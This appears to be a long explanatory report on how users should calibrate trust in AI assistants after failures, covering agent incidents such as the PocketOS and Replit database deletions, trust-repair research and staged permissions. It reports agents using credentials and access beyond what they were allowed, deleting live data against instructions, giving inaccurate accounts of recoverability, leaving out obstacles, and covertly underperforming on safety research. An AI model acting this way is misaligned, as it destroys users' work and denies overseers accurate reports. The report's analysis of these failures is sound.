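| Poor judgment | Trust it less with code that acts on real files before anyone has tested it | Trust it less if it guessed something it could have looked up | Little change | Trust it less, above all with deletions it proposes itself |
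| Missing information | Trust it less on a new computer or an unfamiliar project | Trust it less where important sources are unavailable | Check facts that it had to fill in | Give it a record of what is in use before it starts |
| Excess permission | Keep live systems out of its reach | Remove access to passwords and private files | Let it draft but not send | Confine it to the folder in question |
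| Absent backups | Keep a copy outside the project folder | Little change | Keep the old version if it edits the only copy | Wait until a test restore has worked |

Only poor judgment and missing information are reasons to expect worse work from the assistant. If she lowers her trust when the problem was a missing backup, she'll spend more time checking letters, and her files will still be just as easy to lose.

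The PocketOS case fits more than one row. Crane's token was too powerful, which is a permissions problem, but the agent also went and found it. The agent's behavior is a reason to worry about any task in which it can read the user's files, including research and drafting, which involve no deletion. A research assistant that comes across a saved password for a paid database could likewise decide to use it. By contrast, the failure to recognize Windows junctions has no obvious bearing on how well an agent summarizes a tax rule.

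How much a failure should lower trust in the agent's other work therefore depends more on which step went wrong than on what the task was called. The clean-up script in the third case was code, so the incident also counts against the agent's coding, but mainly against code that changes real files as soon as it runs. The owner's record of the agent's tested, reversible edits is still good evidence of how the next such edit will go.

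Guessing is the fault most likely to carry over to research. An agent that assumes, without checking, that a volume belongs to the test environment may also give a tax rate from memory instead of opening the official page. The user can find out by checking whether the agent opened its sources in recent research jobs.

### What published incidents cannot show

Most information about these cases comes from people with something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted, so he had reason to stress the faults of Cursor and Railway. Railway used its post to defend its product and promote its newer tools for agents. Grigorev's account is more persuasive because he blames himself and much of it describes what AWS's support staff found. But he was reconstructing a stressful night from memory and whatever records he had.

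The number of articles about an incident can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Several articles covered the loss of 48,000 files, but all of them rely on one developer's account. TechRadar covered it at least twice, the second time in *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026). SC Media UK summarized TechRadar, and Antipov described the same Reddit post in Russian. Antipov also notes that nobody had independently confirmed the size of the loss.

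Early accounts can also stay in circulation after the facts have changed. The OECD's public list of AI incidents has an entry on PocketOS dated 27 April, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Its AI-generated summary reports "significant data loss", which is what Crane believed before Railway recovered the data. The summary and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both report a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, although with large gaps.

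Published incidents also don't give a failure rate. Suppose somebody finds 100 reports of agents deleting files they shouldn't have, and one victim in ten publishes a report, so there were about 1,000 incidents. If agents had done a million clean-up jobs, the rate would be one in 1,000, but if they had done a billion, it would be one in a million. With the invented figures for a shared drive without a backup, the owner should check every job at the first rate and could skip the check at the second. She can't tell from the reports which rate is closer to the truth.

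Published cases are also an unreliable guide to how common each cause is, for a related reason. If a user restores her files from a backup in five minutes, she has little to post about and journalists have little to report. Backups would therefore fail in most published incidents even if they nearly always worked. Cases in which an agent made a terrible decision but a sandbox stopped it also tend to go unreported. Summer Yue's runaway inbox agent might have been one of these if its permissions had been tighter. So these three cases can't show how often the problem is poor judgment rather than bad luck with backups.

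They can show that a particular failure is possible and how it happens, which is enough to design a test. A list compiled by yurukusa, who makes a safety add-on for Claude Code, includes a similar report from before the September incident, in which Claude followed a Windows junction and deleted a user's entire personal folder. Someone selling or promoting protection has a reason to collect frightening examples, but a user can test this one herself. She can back up the computer, put a few worthless files in one folder, link to it from another, and ask the agent to delete the second folder. If the worthless files disappear, she knows this failure can happen on her own setup, which news reports couldn't have told her.

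## What an assistant's apology or explanation is worth

If the user with the shared drive tells her assistant that this year's accounts are missing, it will almost certainly apologize, and it will probably explain what went wrong and say it won't happen again. Researchers call such messages trust repair. Most of their experiments test whether the messages raise trust, which is different from whether they should. An apology can make her feel better about the assistant without making its next deletion any safer.

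### Which apologies people prefer from a chatbot

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people short conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot gave her a wrong reservation time, invented a citation, or suggested nursing and teaching as careers, apparently because of her sex. Alice objected, and the chatbot apologized and corrected itself. Participants chose between two apologies at a time. Each apology was rote (a bare "I'm sorry"), explanatory (giving a cause) or empathic (addressing the harm).

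Overall, people preferred explanatory apologies and liked rote ones least. For the reservation, they clearly favored the explanatory apology, which gave a time zone difference as the cause. For the career advice, they favored the empathic apology, and some saw the explanation that the training data was at fault as an excuse. For the invented citation, the explanatory apology ranked first, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

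Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people couldn't agree about the citation because human conversation has no close parallel to a machine that makes things up and then freely apologizes. The chatbot's wording may also have mattered. It explained that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. That would apply equally to its correct answers, so users can't use it to work out which ones to doubt. After the time zone explanation, by contrast, the user knows to check her other bookings abroad.

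The study measured which apology people preferred, not how much they trusted the chatbot afterwards, and it had no comparison group without an apology. The correction also always worked. After the invented citation, the chatbot offered another paper and Alice accepted it without looking it up, though a real user would have good reason to check.

### Apologies and explanations from robots

The experiments that measured trust before and after a repair message mostly used robots. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 students work with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and counted bricks in another. In each task it succeeded once and failed once. After the failure it showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 100:

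| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Every participant got the apology, so the study can't show how much trust would have returned without it.

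In the fetching task, ratings of the robot's warmth recovered fully. Ratings of its competence fell from the 70s to the low 50s and recovered only to the low 60s. A polite apology is some evidence that a robot is pleasant to work with, so the recovery in warmth ratings makes sense. The partial recovery in competence ratings is harder to justify, because the apology gave participants no new evidence of what the robot could do.

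In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that refused, halfway through, to come and help. Half saw only the message "I'm busy." The others learned that the robot first had to help somebody leave the building. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust fell from about 8 to 4.26 without the explanation and 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, it had risen to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it. The explanation did little to reduce the initial loss of trust but seems to have helped people regain it.

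This robot had a good reason to refuse, though, and its explanation was true, so it hadn't made a mistake. The closest equivalent is an assistant that declines to delete a folder because somebody is still using it, which is very different from one that has already deleted it. A longer questionnaire that participants filled in before and after the game also showed a much smaller difference between the groups. Trust fell by 6.4 points out of 100 without the explanation and 5.8 with it.

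Other robot experiments contradict each other. Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude* (2022) lists three earlier studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they didn't, and one in which they made matters worse. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe a study in which trust fell further when a robot promised to improve and then failed again than when it offered no response.

The sizes of these effects probably don't transfer to AI assistants, because a user typing to one sees no sad face and may have already read hundreds of chatbot apologies. The finding about broken promises seems more likely to transfer, because an assistant can easily write "it won't happen again" when nothing about it has changed.

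### Whether apologies wear out

In Esterwood and Robert's study "Three strikes and you are out!", 240 people worked with a robot that made repeated mistakes. After each one, the robot apologized, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. According to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023), none of these strategies had fully repaired the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes.

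The study can't show that apologies work at first and then lose their effect, because it measured trustworthiness only once, as Esterwood (2023) acknowledges in *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction*. An apology that never worked would have produced the same result as one that worked twice and then stopped working.

Two related experiments did measure trust around each mistake, using a simulated warehouse robot that picked the wrong box three times in ten. *Having the Right Attitude* had 100 participants, 20 for each of the four messages and 20 for silence. It found no significant difference between these groups in how much trust fell after the first, second or third mistake. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

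In the other experiment, which had 400 participants, Esterwood and Robert (2023, *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*) found that apologies worked better on people who thought the robot could have feelings, and kept working on them after repeated mistakes. They drew the same conclusion about denials, but the pattern for denials wasn't significantly different from the one for a silent robot. Overall, the evidence that apologies lose their effect is weaker than the slogan suggests.

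Even an apology that continues to restore trust may be bad for the user. The warehouse robot picked three wrong boxes regardless of what it told people or what they believed about its feelings. Esterwood and Robert warn that if a robot can't improve at a task but is good at repairing trust, people will trust it when they shouldn't.

A little of the evidence is about AI agents rather than robots. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) describes people who use agents as companions. One told her agent that it had hurt her, discussed design changes with it, and generally felt that trust could be restored. Another changed her agent's permissions to read-only after it modified files on her computer and disrupted its own messaging connection. A third ran out of patience after repeated problems. These are individual accounts, but the read-only setting protects the files even if the agent has explained the problem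 wrongly, which no conversation can do.

### Trust that the machine does not deserve

An experiment on hospital deliveries shows how a successful repair can leave people worse off. Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, analyzed the choices of 16 people who could either send a simulated robot to deliver medicine or steer it themselves. On its own, the robot failed a quarter of the time and then gave one of four kinds of message. From people's choices, the researchers estimated how each message affected trust, which their model treated as either high or low:

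| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust stayed high | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

A successful delivery turned low trust into high trust 21% of the time, about twice as often as the best message did. These figures are rough because the study had only 16 participants.

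In the game, participants gained 50 points if the robot delivered successfully, lost 100 if it failed, and gained 30 if they steered it themselves. The robot succeeded 75% of the time when sent alone, so that choice earned an average of 12.5 points (0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100), less than half of what steering earned. Sending it alone would have earned more than steering only if it succeeded more than 87% of the time. Any message that kept people's trust in the robot high therefore encouraged them to make the choice that earned fewer points on average.

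Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denials when the robot is at fault, but their long explanations were also misleading. According to one, a smudge on the robot's cameras had caused the failure, and a staff member had cleaned the lens. The experimenters had actually set the failure rate in advance, so the next robot was no more reliable than the last.

An apology should raise trust only to the extent that the assistant is more likely to give it when the problem is solved than when it isn't. Suppose that after the deletion, the user thinks there is a 30% chance that the fault won't recur. If the assistant would write "it won't happen again" whether or not the fault was fixed, she should still think 30% after reading it. Ashktorab and colleagues observe that chatbots take responsibility for almost anything the user is unhappy with, so a chatbot's apology should barely change her estimate.

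A trial on a copy of the folder would tell her more. If an assistant without the fault would pass the trial 95% of the time and one with the fault 40% of the time, a pass should raise her estimate to about 50%:

**(0.3 × 0.95) / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.40) = 0.50**

### Where a model's explanation comes from

A language model explains its mistake the same way it produces any other text, by generating words that fit what came before. For an agent, that usually includes the user's instructions, the commands it ran and their results, so it can often state correctly which command deleted the files.

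The conversation doesn't record the computation that led the model to choose that command, so the model writes a reason that fits the events, much as an outsider might after reading the same transcript. The reason may be correct, especially if the agent had written out its plan beforehand, but its fluency isn't evidence that it is. If the software has replaced older messages with a summary, even the account of which commands ran may be incomplete.

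Some explanations are still useful because the user can test them. If the assistant says it confused the day and the month in the files' dates, she can give it a folder of files she doesn't need, with ambiguous dates, and see which ones it deletes. She can't run a test like that if it says only that it was careless.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune reported, largely from his social media posts, that during a code freeze, when nothing in the live system was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

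When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said, "This was a catastrophic failure on my part." Some of its statements turned out to be much more accurate than others.

| What the agent told Lemkin | What proved true |
|---|---|
| It had run commands without authorization | Replit's chief executive confirmed that it had deleted production data and called this unacceptable |
| It had panicked when database queries came back empty | Nothing in the published account could confirm or refute this |
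| It had destroyed months of work | Lemkin recovered the data |
| A rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work | Recovery was possible, and Lemkin managed it manually |

The agent was right that it had broken the rules but wrong about whether the data was gone, which was what Lemkin most needed to know. An agent's confession and its claims about the damage rest on different information, even though a frank confession can make the agent seem reliable about both. The instructions it had broken were part of the conversation, as they were for the PocketOS agent that quoted its own safety rule after deleting a database. Whether a rollback would work depended on Replit's systems, so the agent needed to try one or look up whether it was possible.

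Lemkin suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or didn't know what recovery options existed. He told Fortune that he would have challenged it if he had known then what he had since learned. Challenging it would have been consistent with the checking rule. Suppose the lost data is worth £20,000 and an hour with the provider's support staff costs £50. Asking them is worthwhile if there is more than a 1 in 400 chance that the agent is wrong and the staff can recover the data. It is safer to copy whatever is left before attempting recovery, because a failed attempt can overwrite it.

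Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and starting work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is a better reason to trust the agent than its confession, because it restricts what the agent can reach no matter how it behaves.

### What an assistant leaves out

An apology at least lets the user know that something went wrong, but often she finds out only when she discovers the damage herself. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public reports about Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. No report described noticing a problem before the agent began to act, and in 16 incidents the user noticed only after the damage had occurred. Yan chose well-documented incidents, so these counts don't show how common late discovery is.

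Newer models don't necessarily report problems better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) found that these two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two other tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. It completed about 10% of graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research.

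A missing file can matter as much as a wrong answer. If the user asks for a summary of five tax documents and the assistant can open only four, the summary may be accurate and still leave out the rule she needed.

Fewer errors and fewer admissions can also combine in a misleading way. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assistant makes errors on 10% of jobs and reports 80% of them, while its successor makes errors on 8% and reports 60%:

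| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with an error | 10% | 8% |
| Jobs with an error it reports | 8% | 4.8% |
| Jobs with an error it doesn't report | 2% | 3.2% |

Errors have fallen by 20%, but she will think they have fallen by 40% if she relies on the assistant's own reports. The errors she doesn't hear about have risen by 60%.

Research based on users' complaints has a similar limitation. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) covers 20,574 real coding sessions, but it counts a breakdown only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected, so it misses skipped steps that nobody noticed.

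The user can test for omissions directly by creating an obstacle, such as asking for a summary of five documents but supplying only four, and seeing whether the assistant mentions the missing one. A single omission would be informative. Ten tests without an omission would be reassuring, but too few to be conclusive.

### What a useful report contains

After a failure, the user needs to decide what to do next, and a good report gives her the facts for that decision. For the missing accounts, it might look like this:

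| Part of the report | Example | How she can check it |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant did | It deleted 312 files from two folders at 14:05, and no command is still running | The drive's activity log |
| What was lost | A list of the files, with their folders and dates | The file list in the last backup |
| What she can recover | The drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, but the assistant hasn't tried to restore any | Restoring one file |
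| What is unknown | Whether anybody edited the accounts after the last backup | Asking the people who use them |
| Where the records are | The location of the activity log and of the assistant's list of commands | Opening both |

The third row distinguishes what the assistant has tested from what it expects. If Replit's agent had told Lemkin that it hadn't tried a rollback, he would have known what to do next. The fourth row is the easiest to leave out, because a report with no gaps looks more competent.

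The log should come from the system that the assistant acted on, not from the assistant, and even then it may mislead. In one of Yan's cases, a developer wrote rules to stop Gemini CLI from deleting branches, which are separate lines of work in a code project. The program listed all 14 rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch. In another case, resuming a task displayed an old history as if it were current. Yan found that recovery often meant deciding which record of the system's state was correct.

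Yan's method for judging the incidents would also work for a user reading an assistant's report. It separates people's claims, log records, explanations from the software's maintainers and the researcher's inferences, and it doesn't count repeated copies of one account as extra evidence. If the user asks the assistant three times why it deleted the accounts and gets the same answer each time, she still has only one source.

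Reporting a mistake early can be worth more than explaining it well. Suppose restoring the accounts costs £50 while the deleted files are still in the drive's trash, and losing them for good costs £20,000. If the assistant never reports a mistaken deletion and she always finds out too late, each mistake costs £20,000. If it reports 80% of them immediately, the average cost falls to £4,040, even if it never explains why they happened.

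### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and both call for honesty. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is more explicit about mistakes. Its standards of good professional work for Claude include being honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is and what it got wrong. It also tells Claude not to deliberately deliver weaker work while pretending otherwise, and to take ownership of its mistakes without excessive self-reproach. By these standards, a confession like the Replit agent's would be too dramatic, as well as wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

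OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) includes honesty and transparency among the five values that organize its guidance. A February 2025 edition of the Spec already treated deliberately withholding information that would change a user's decision as a kind of lying. Knowing that a missing file stopped part of a job would often change a user's decision, although an assistant can also fail to mention it without meaning to mislead.

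These documents cover much of what a useful report needs, above all what the assistant did and what information it lacks. But an honest report can still be inaccurate. A model could meet both companies' standards and still wrongly tell a user that her files are gone, because it has no information about the backup. A rule about honesty also doesn't provide an independent log, which the product's maker has to build.

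The documents also describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI's own tests show that its models sometimes fall short of them. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce how often the GPT-6.2 models fail to mention obstacles. A user of another assistant could try a standing instruction, such as "list anything you could not open, finish or check", and test it with the missing document.

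## How far trust should fall, and how it should be restored

Suppose the drive's log shows that the assistant deleted this year's accounts because it misread the dates on the files. The user still has to decide how much less to trust it with the next clean-up, whether to trust it less with code and letters too, and what would justify restoring that trust. People react to failures very differently. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of respondents said their trust hadn't changed after language models presented false statements to them as fact, 20% reported a minor decrease, and 31% a significant loss. Some of that 31% seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example.

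### Counting one failure across several tasks

A more consistent method is to keep a separate tally of successes and failures for each kind of task. When the assistant fails at one task, the user adds a full failure to that task's tally and a fraction of a failure, s, to each of the others. The fraction is her estimate of the chance that the other task shares the cause:

**new expected failure rate = (failures + s) / (successes + failures + s)**

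For the misread dates, she might choose 0.3 for coding, because programs often handle dates, and 0.05 for drafting. All the figures are invented.

| Task | Successes and failures so far | s | Expected failure rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 50 and 1 | 1 | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Coding | 95 and 5 | 0.3 | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| Drafting | 190 and 10 | 0.05 | 5.00% | 5.02% |

The length of the record matters as well as s. With only a tenth as many coding results, the same 0.3 would have raised the coding rate from 5.0% to 7.8%.

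Statisticians use a similar method when they reuse data from an earlier clinical trial. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) explains the *power prior*, which gives the old data a weight between 0 and 1. A user can discount results from before a change of model in much the same way. Soh and colleagues' model of trust in robots also spreads evidence between tasks, but according to how similar the tasks seem to people, whereas s here depends on whether the tasks share a cause.

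Unlike the power prior, this method carries over failures but not successes, so she has to use it sparingly. At 400 code changes a month and a 5% failure rate, the assistant makes 20 coding mistakes a month. Carrying each one over to the deletion tally at a weight of 0.3 would add six failures and raise her expected failure rate for deletion from 2.0% to over 11%, even if all four of that month's deletions went well. If she carried over the successes too, coding results would make up about two-thirds of the deletion tally. It is better to carry over only failures with a cause she hadn't already allowed for. She already expects routine bugs in coding, and they are weak evidence about deletion.

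If she knows exactly what triggers a failure, she can also split the task by whether the trigger is present. An assistant that deletes files through Windows links may do so nearly every time a folder contains one, but never in other folders. A failure rate averaged over all folders would be too low for folders with links and too high for the rest.

### When the assistant ignored an instruction

Now suppose she instead learns from the log that the assistant read the dates correctly but deleted the accounts folder to free up space, after she had told it to leave that folder alone. Coding and drafting also depend on the assistant following instructions, so she raises s to 0.8 for coding and 0.5 for drafting. Their expected failure rates rise to 5.8% and 5.2%.

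These increases are still small, and they understate the problem. Most of the 95 successful code changes gave the assistant no reason to break an instruction, so they are weak evidence that it won't break one. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) makes the related security point that evidence of an agent's competence doesn't show it will resist malicious text meant to redirect it.

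Respect for limits therefore needs its own tally, which counts only jobs where breaking an instruction would have made the work easier. Suppose she had expected the assistant to break such an instruction about 1% of the time on every task, and represents that doubt as a small fraction of a failure:

| Task | Instructions kept and broken so far | s | Expected rate of breaking them before | After |
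|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 30 and 0.3 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Coding | 20 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Drafting | 5 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 9.9% |

The incident barely changed her overall expectations for coding, but it made her almost five times as worried that the assistant will ignore an instruction there. Drafting has the lowest s but the largest increase, because only a handful of letters tested the assistant's restraint. That matters little while the assistant can only write drafts, but it is a good reason not to let the assistant send them.

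### Why a small change in the rate can mean a large change in permission

How much freedom to allow depends on the average loss, not on the failure rate alone. For the misread dates, the increases look very different in money:

| Task | Rise in expected failure rate | Loss from an uncaught error | Rise in average loss per unchecked job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, no backup | 1.9 points | £20,000 | £377 |
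| Coding | 0.28 points | £500 | £1.42 |
| Drafting | 0.02 points | £40 | £0.01 |

Suppose each clean-up saves her £50 of work, and she reads the list of files first, which costs £1 and catches 90% of mistakes. Before the failure, the mistakes she missed would have cost an average of £39 per job, leaving her about £10 ahead. Afterwards they would cost £77, leaving her £28 behind. A rise in risk of less than two percentage points is therefore enough reason to take the job away from the assistant until she has a backup or a fix. The assistant's permissions for coding and drafting can stay the same.

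*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also bases permissions on the stakes. It suggests standing permissions for routine tasks that are low-stakes and easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to the risk for high-stakes tasks.

A failure can also show that she misjudged how much a failure would cost. Suppose she thought a backup limited the loss to £50, but the assistant deleted the backup along with the files. The average loss from an unchecked job then rises from about £1 to £769, because the higher failure rate roughly doubles it and the corrected loss per failure multiplies it by 400.

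The corrected loss applies to every job the assistant does with the same access, whatever the value of s. If the assistant can reach that backup while writing code, she should restrict its access during coding too, even though she has hardly any new reason to doubt its code.

### What it costs to correct too much or too little

If she changes nothing after the failure, she loses £28 on each clean-up, but she would lose more by giving up the assistant entirely. Suppose each code change saves her £20 of work, and her tests catch 80% of errors. Errors the tests miss cost her £5.00 per change on average before the deletion failure and £5.28 after it. If she stopped coding with the assistant, she would lose about £15 per change, even though the average cost of errors had risen by only 28 pence.

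People are especially likely to lower their trust too little when they can't see the assistant's mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a language model, which argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the model 67% of the time if it had a record of good advice and 21% of the time if its record was bad. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one.

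Five conversations are a short trial, and the researchers chose questions that people found hard. In an earlier check, people got only 47% of these two-option questions right, so participants had little chance of spotting bad advice unaided. The task was more like asking an assistant about an unfamiliar tax rule than asking it for code that has to pass tests.

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) shows how much harm too much checking can do, although it tested language models instead of people. Four agents each solved one puzzle, and the team escaped if one of them submitted all four answers correctly. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that submitted a wrong answer died, but if nobody submitted anything in a round, the game eliminated an agent at random. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that made it fail in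 certain games.

In the games with a partner that sometimes failed, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 5.6 checks per game and survived 44% of the time, while GPT-5.1 made 1.9 and survived 84% of the time. Nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Flash's deaths (99%) came from rounds in which nobody submitted an answer. The result shows that checking everything can fail badly when work has to get done, but because the rules penalize delay severely, it doesn't show that heavy checking is usually worse than misplaced trust.

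After a failure, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the partner that had failed, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the whole team more. Targeting the failed partner didn't guarantee a good result, since GPT-5.1 scored best in every scenario but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored near the bottom when failures repeated.

Trust generally returned more slowly than it had formed, and the timing of failures mattered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its checks at the unreliable partner after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the same two failures were four games apart. Chen notes that simply counting evidence wouldn't produce this difference. Responding more strongly to consecutive failures may still be sensible, because failures close together suggest that their cause is still present. A user who sees two similar failures in one week should therefore look for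 a common cause before relying on her counts.

### Returning freedom in stages

The aim of restoring trust is to make it accurate, which may leave it lower than before. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) found the highest trust in the scenario with an unreliable robot, where only 33% of tasks succeeded. Because the people were simulated, the result doesn't show how often this happens in real teams, but renewed confidence isn't proof that a problem has gone away.

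The user can return freedom in four stages, each of which gives her different evidence:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | What she learns | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Name the files it would delete | Whether it chooses the right files | What it does when it can delete them |
| Preview | Prepare the deletion and wait for approval | Whether the result matches the preview | What it does without supervision |
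| Copies or backed-up data | Delete without asking, where she can undo it | Whether the whole process works, including the tools | Whether the live drive differs from the copy |
| Wider freedom | Delete without asking, within fixed limits | How it performs in ordinary use | Whether there are errors she hasn't looked for |

Mistakes have to be visible at every stage. When the assistant only gives advice, the results from Jones and colleagues suggest that she should decide about a sample of files herself before reading its list, or the assistant may talk her into a wrong choice. At the preview stage, she can later compare the preview with the drive's log. The students who worked with Pochampally and colleagues wanted a preview stage for their emails.

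She gets the most evidence for her time by having the assistant work on copies. She can run dozens of trials in an afternoon and include difficult cases, such as ambiguous dates, a link to another folder, or a folder that the assistant must leave alone. These trials put nothing at risk, so she can start them while the assistant is still limited to advice on the live drive. Many developers want safeguards like this. In 59% of the answers about granting more autonomy in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers asked for agents that people can limit, observe or reverse.

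She can use the checking rule to work out how much evidence is enough. If she has a backup that the assistant can't reach, reading the list is no longer worth her time once fewer than one in 45 clean-ups has a harmful error. Her tally after the failure is 50 successes and two failures, so she needs 39 more clean-ups without an error, which takes nine months at one a week. If she counts a trial on a copy as half a real clean-up, she needs 78 error-free trials on varied folders instead, which might take a day or two.

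If the files have no backup, the limit is one in 18,000, and she would need about 36,000 successes. She could not collect a record that long, so she should permanently rule out letting the assistant delete such files unchecked.

Zhang and Zhang propose this kind of fixed ceiling. In their scheme, an agent's authority can shrink at any time but can grow only with supporting evidence, and only a new decision by the user can raise the ceiling. They criticize schemes in which an agent can earn unlimited autonomy through good performance, partly because the agent often produces the evidence itself, for example by running its own tests. Their scheme also suspends a permission when the agent or its task changes in a way the user hasn't agreed to, such as moving from drafting a message to sending it.

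Their proof that the agent can't exceed the ceiling assumes that a monitor outside its control sees every relevant action and judges its effects correctly. They haven't tested the scheme on real agents, and they acknowledge that choosing the ceiling is still difficult. A ceiling that is too high gives little protection, and one that is too low interrupts useful work.

### A tested fix, a waiting period and a promise

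Some organizations use waiting periods to decide when to give an agent more freedom. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) describes four levels, named after jobs from "Intern" to "Principal". An agent spends at least two weeks with read-only access, at least four recommending actions for approval, and at least eight acting and notifying people afterwards, before working autonomously in one area. At the highest level, any significant incident automatically demotes the agent.

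The amount of evidence eight weeks provides depends on how often the assistant does the task. An assistant that makes 20 code changes per working day makes about 800 in that time, and a perfect record would support a failure rate below 0.4%. If it does one clean-up a week, it does only eight, and a perfect record would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 31%.

The framework also requires people to have accepted more than 95% of an agent's recommendations before it can act without approval. That is a weak test if people approve recommendations without reading them, as the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment often seemed to do.

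A more useful requirement, for the two highest levels, is that the organization has found the root cause of any incident and verified the fix. Suppose the user thinks the assistant misread the dates because her request didn't specify their format. She runs the original request ten times on copies of the folder, and the assistant makes the mistake in five. She then adds the date format to the request, and the assistant makes no mistakes in ten more runs. If the new wording had made no difference, the chance of ten runs without a mistake would be only about one in 1,000.

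She would learn much less by waiting. If the problem comes up in one of every 50 ordinary clean-ups, there is a 92% chance that it won't appear in four weekly clean-ups, even if she has fixed nothing. She would learn even less from a promise by the assistant.

After a successful test, she might count the original failure as only a tenth of a failure. Her expected failure rate for deletion would then be 2.15%, just under the threshold of one in 45 (2.22%) for skipping the check when she has a safe backup. The test covers only the cause she found, so she should also try the new wording on ordinary folders in case it creates another problem.

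If she can't reproduce the mistake with the original request, correct answers to the new one are little evidence that the change helped. She should then follow a cautious practice from safety engineering, which is to keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright showing that, when software fails during testing and is then repaired, this practice is more cautious than starting a new record.

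In one example, an assessor wants a 99% chance that the software will handle its next 46 requests correctly. If it never fails during testing, she needs 4,602 test requests. One failure raises the total to 9,229 and two raise it to 13,855, so each failure adds roughly another full round of testing.

### Simpler rules for people who won't keep counts

Few users will keep a tally for every task, but software could do it for them. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that records which changes a developer approves, refuses or corrects, and uses this record to decide when to ask for approval in future. The developer can withdraw one permission, such as the one for a particular part of a project, without resetting the rest.

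In a small test that used only simulated developers, Hedwig asked a cautious developer for approval six times in 11 operations, including for all four operations that another AI model judged to need it. Claude Code, with the developer's preferences written down as instructions, asked twice, both times for one of those four. With a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times when it didn't need to. Learning from approvals also has a weakness, because a developer who approves everything without reading may teach the agent to ask less often.

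After a failure, a user without such a tool could move the assistant down one stage for the failed task and any other task that could fail for the same reason. She could move it back up after 20 varied trials without a repeat. This rule doesn't account for how long the assistant's record was before the failure. It suits work that she can undo, because 20 clean trials rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

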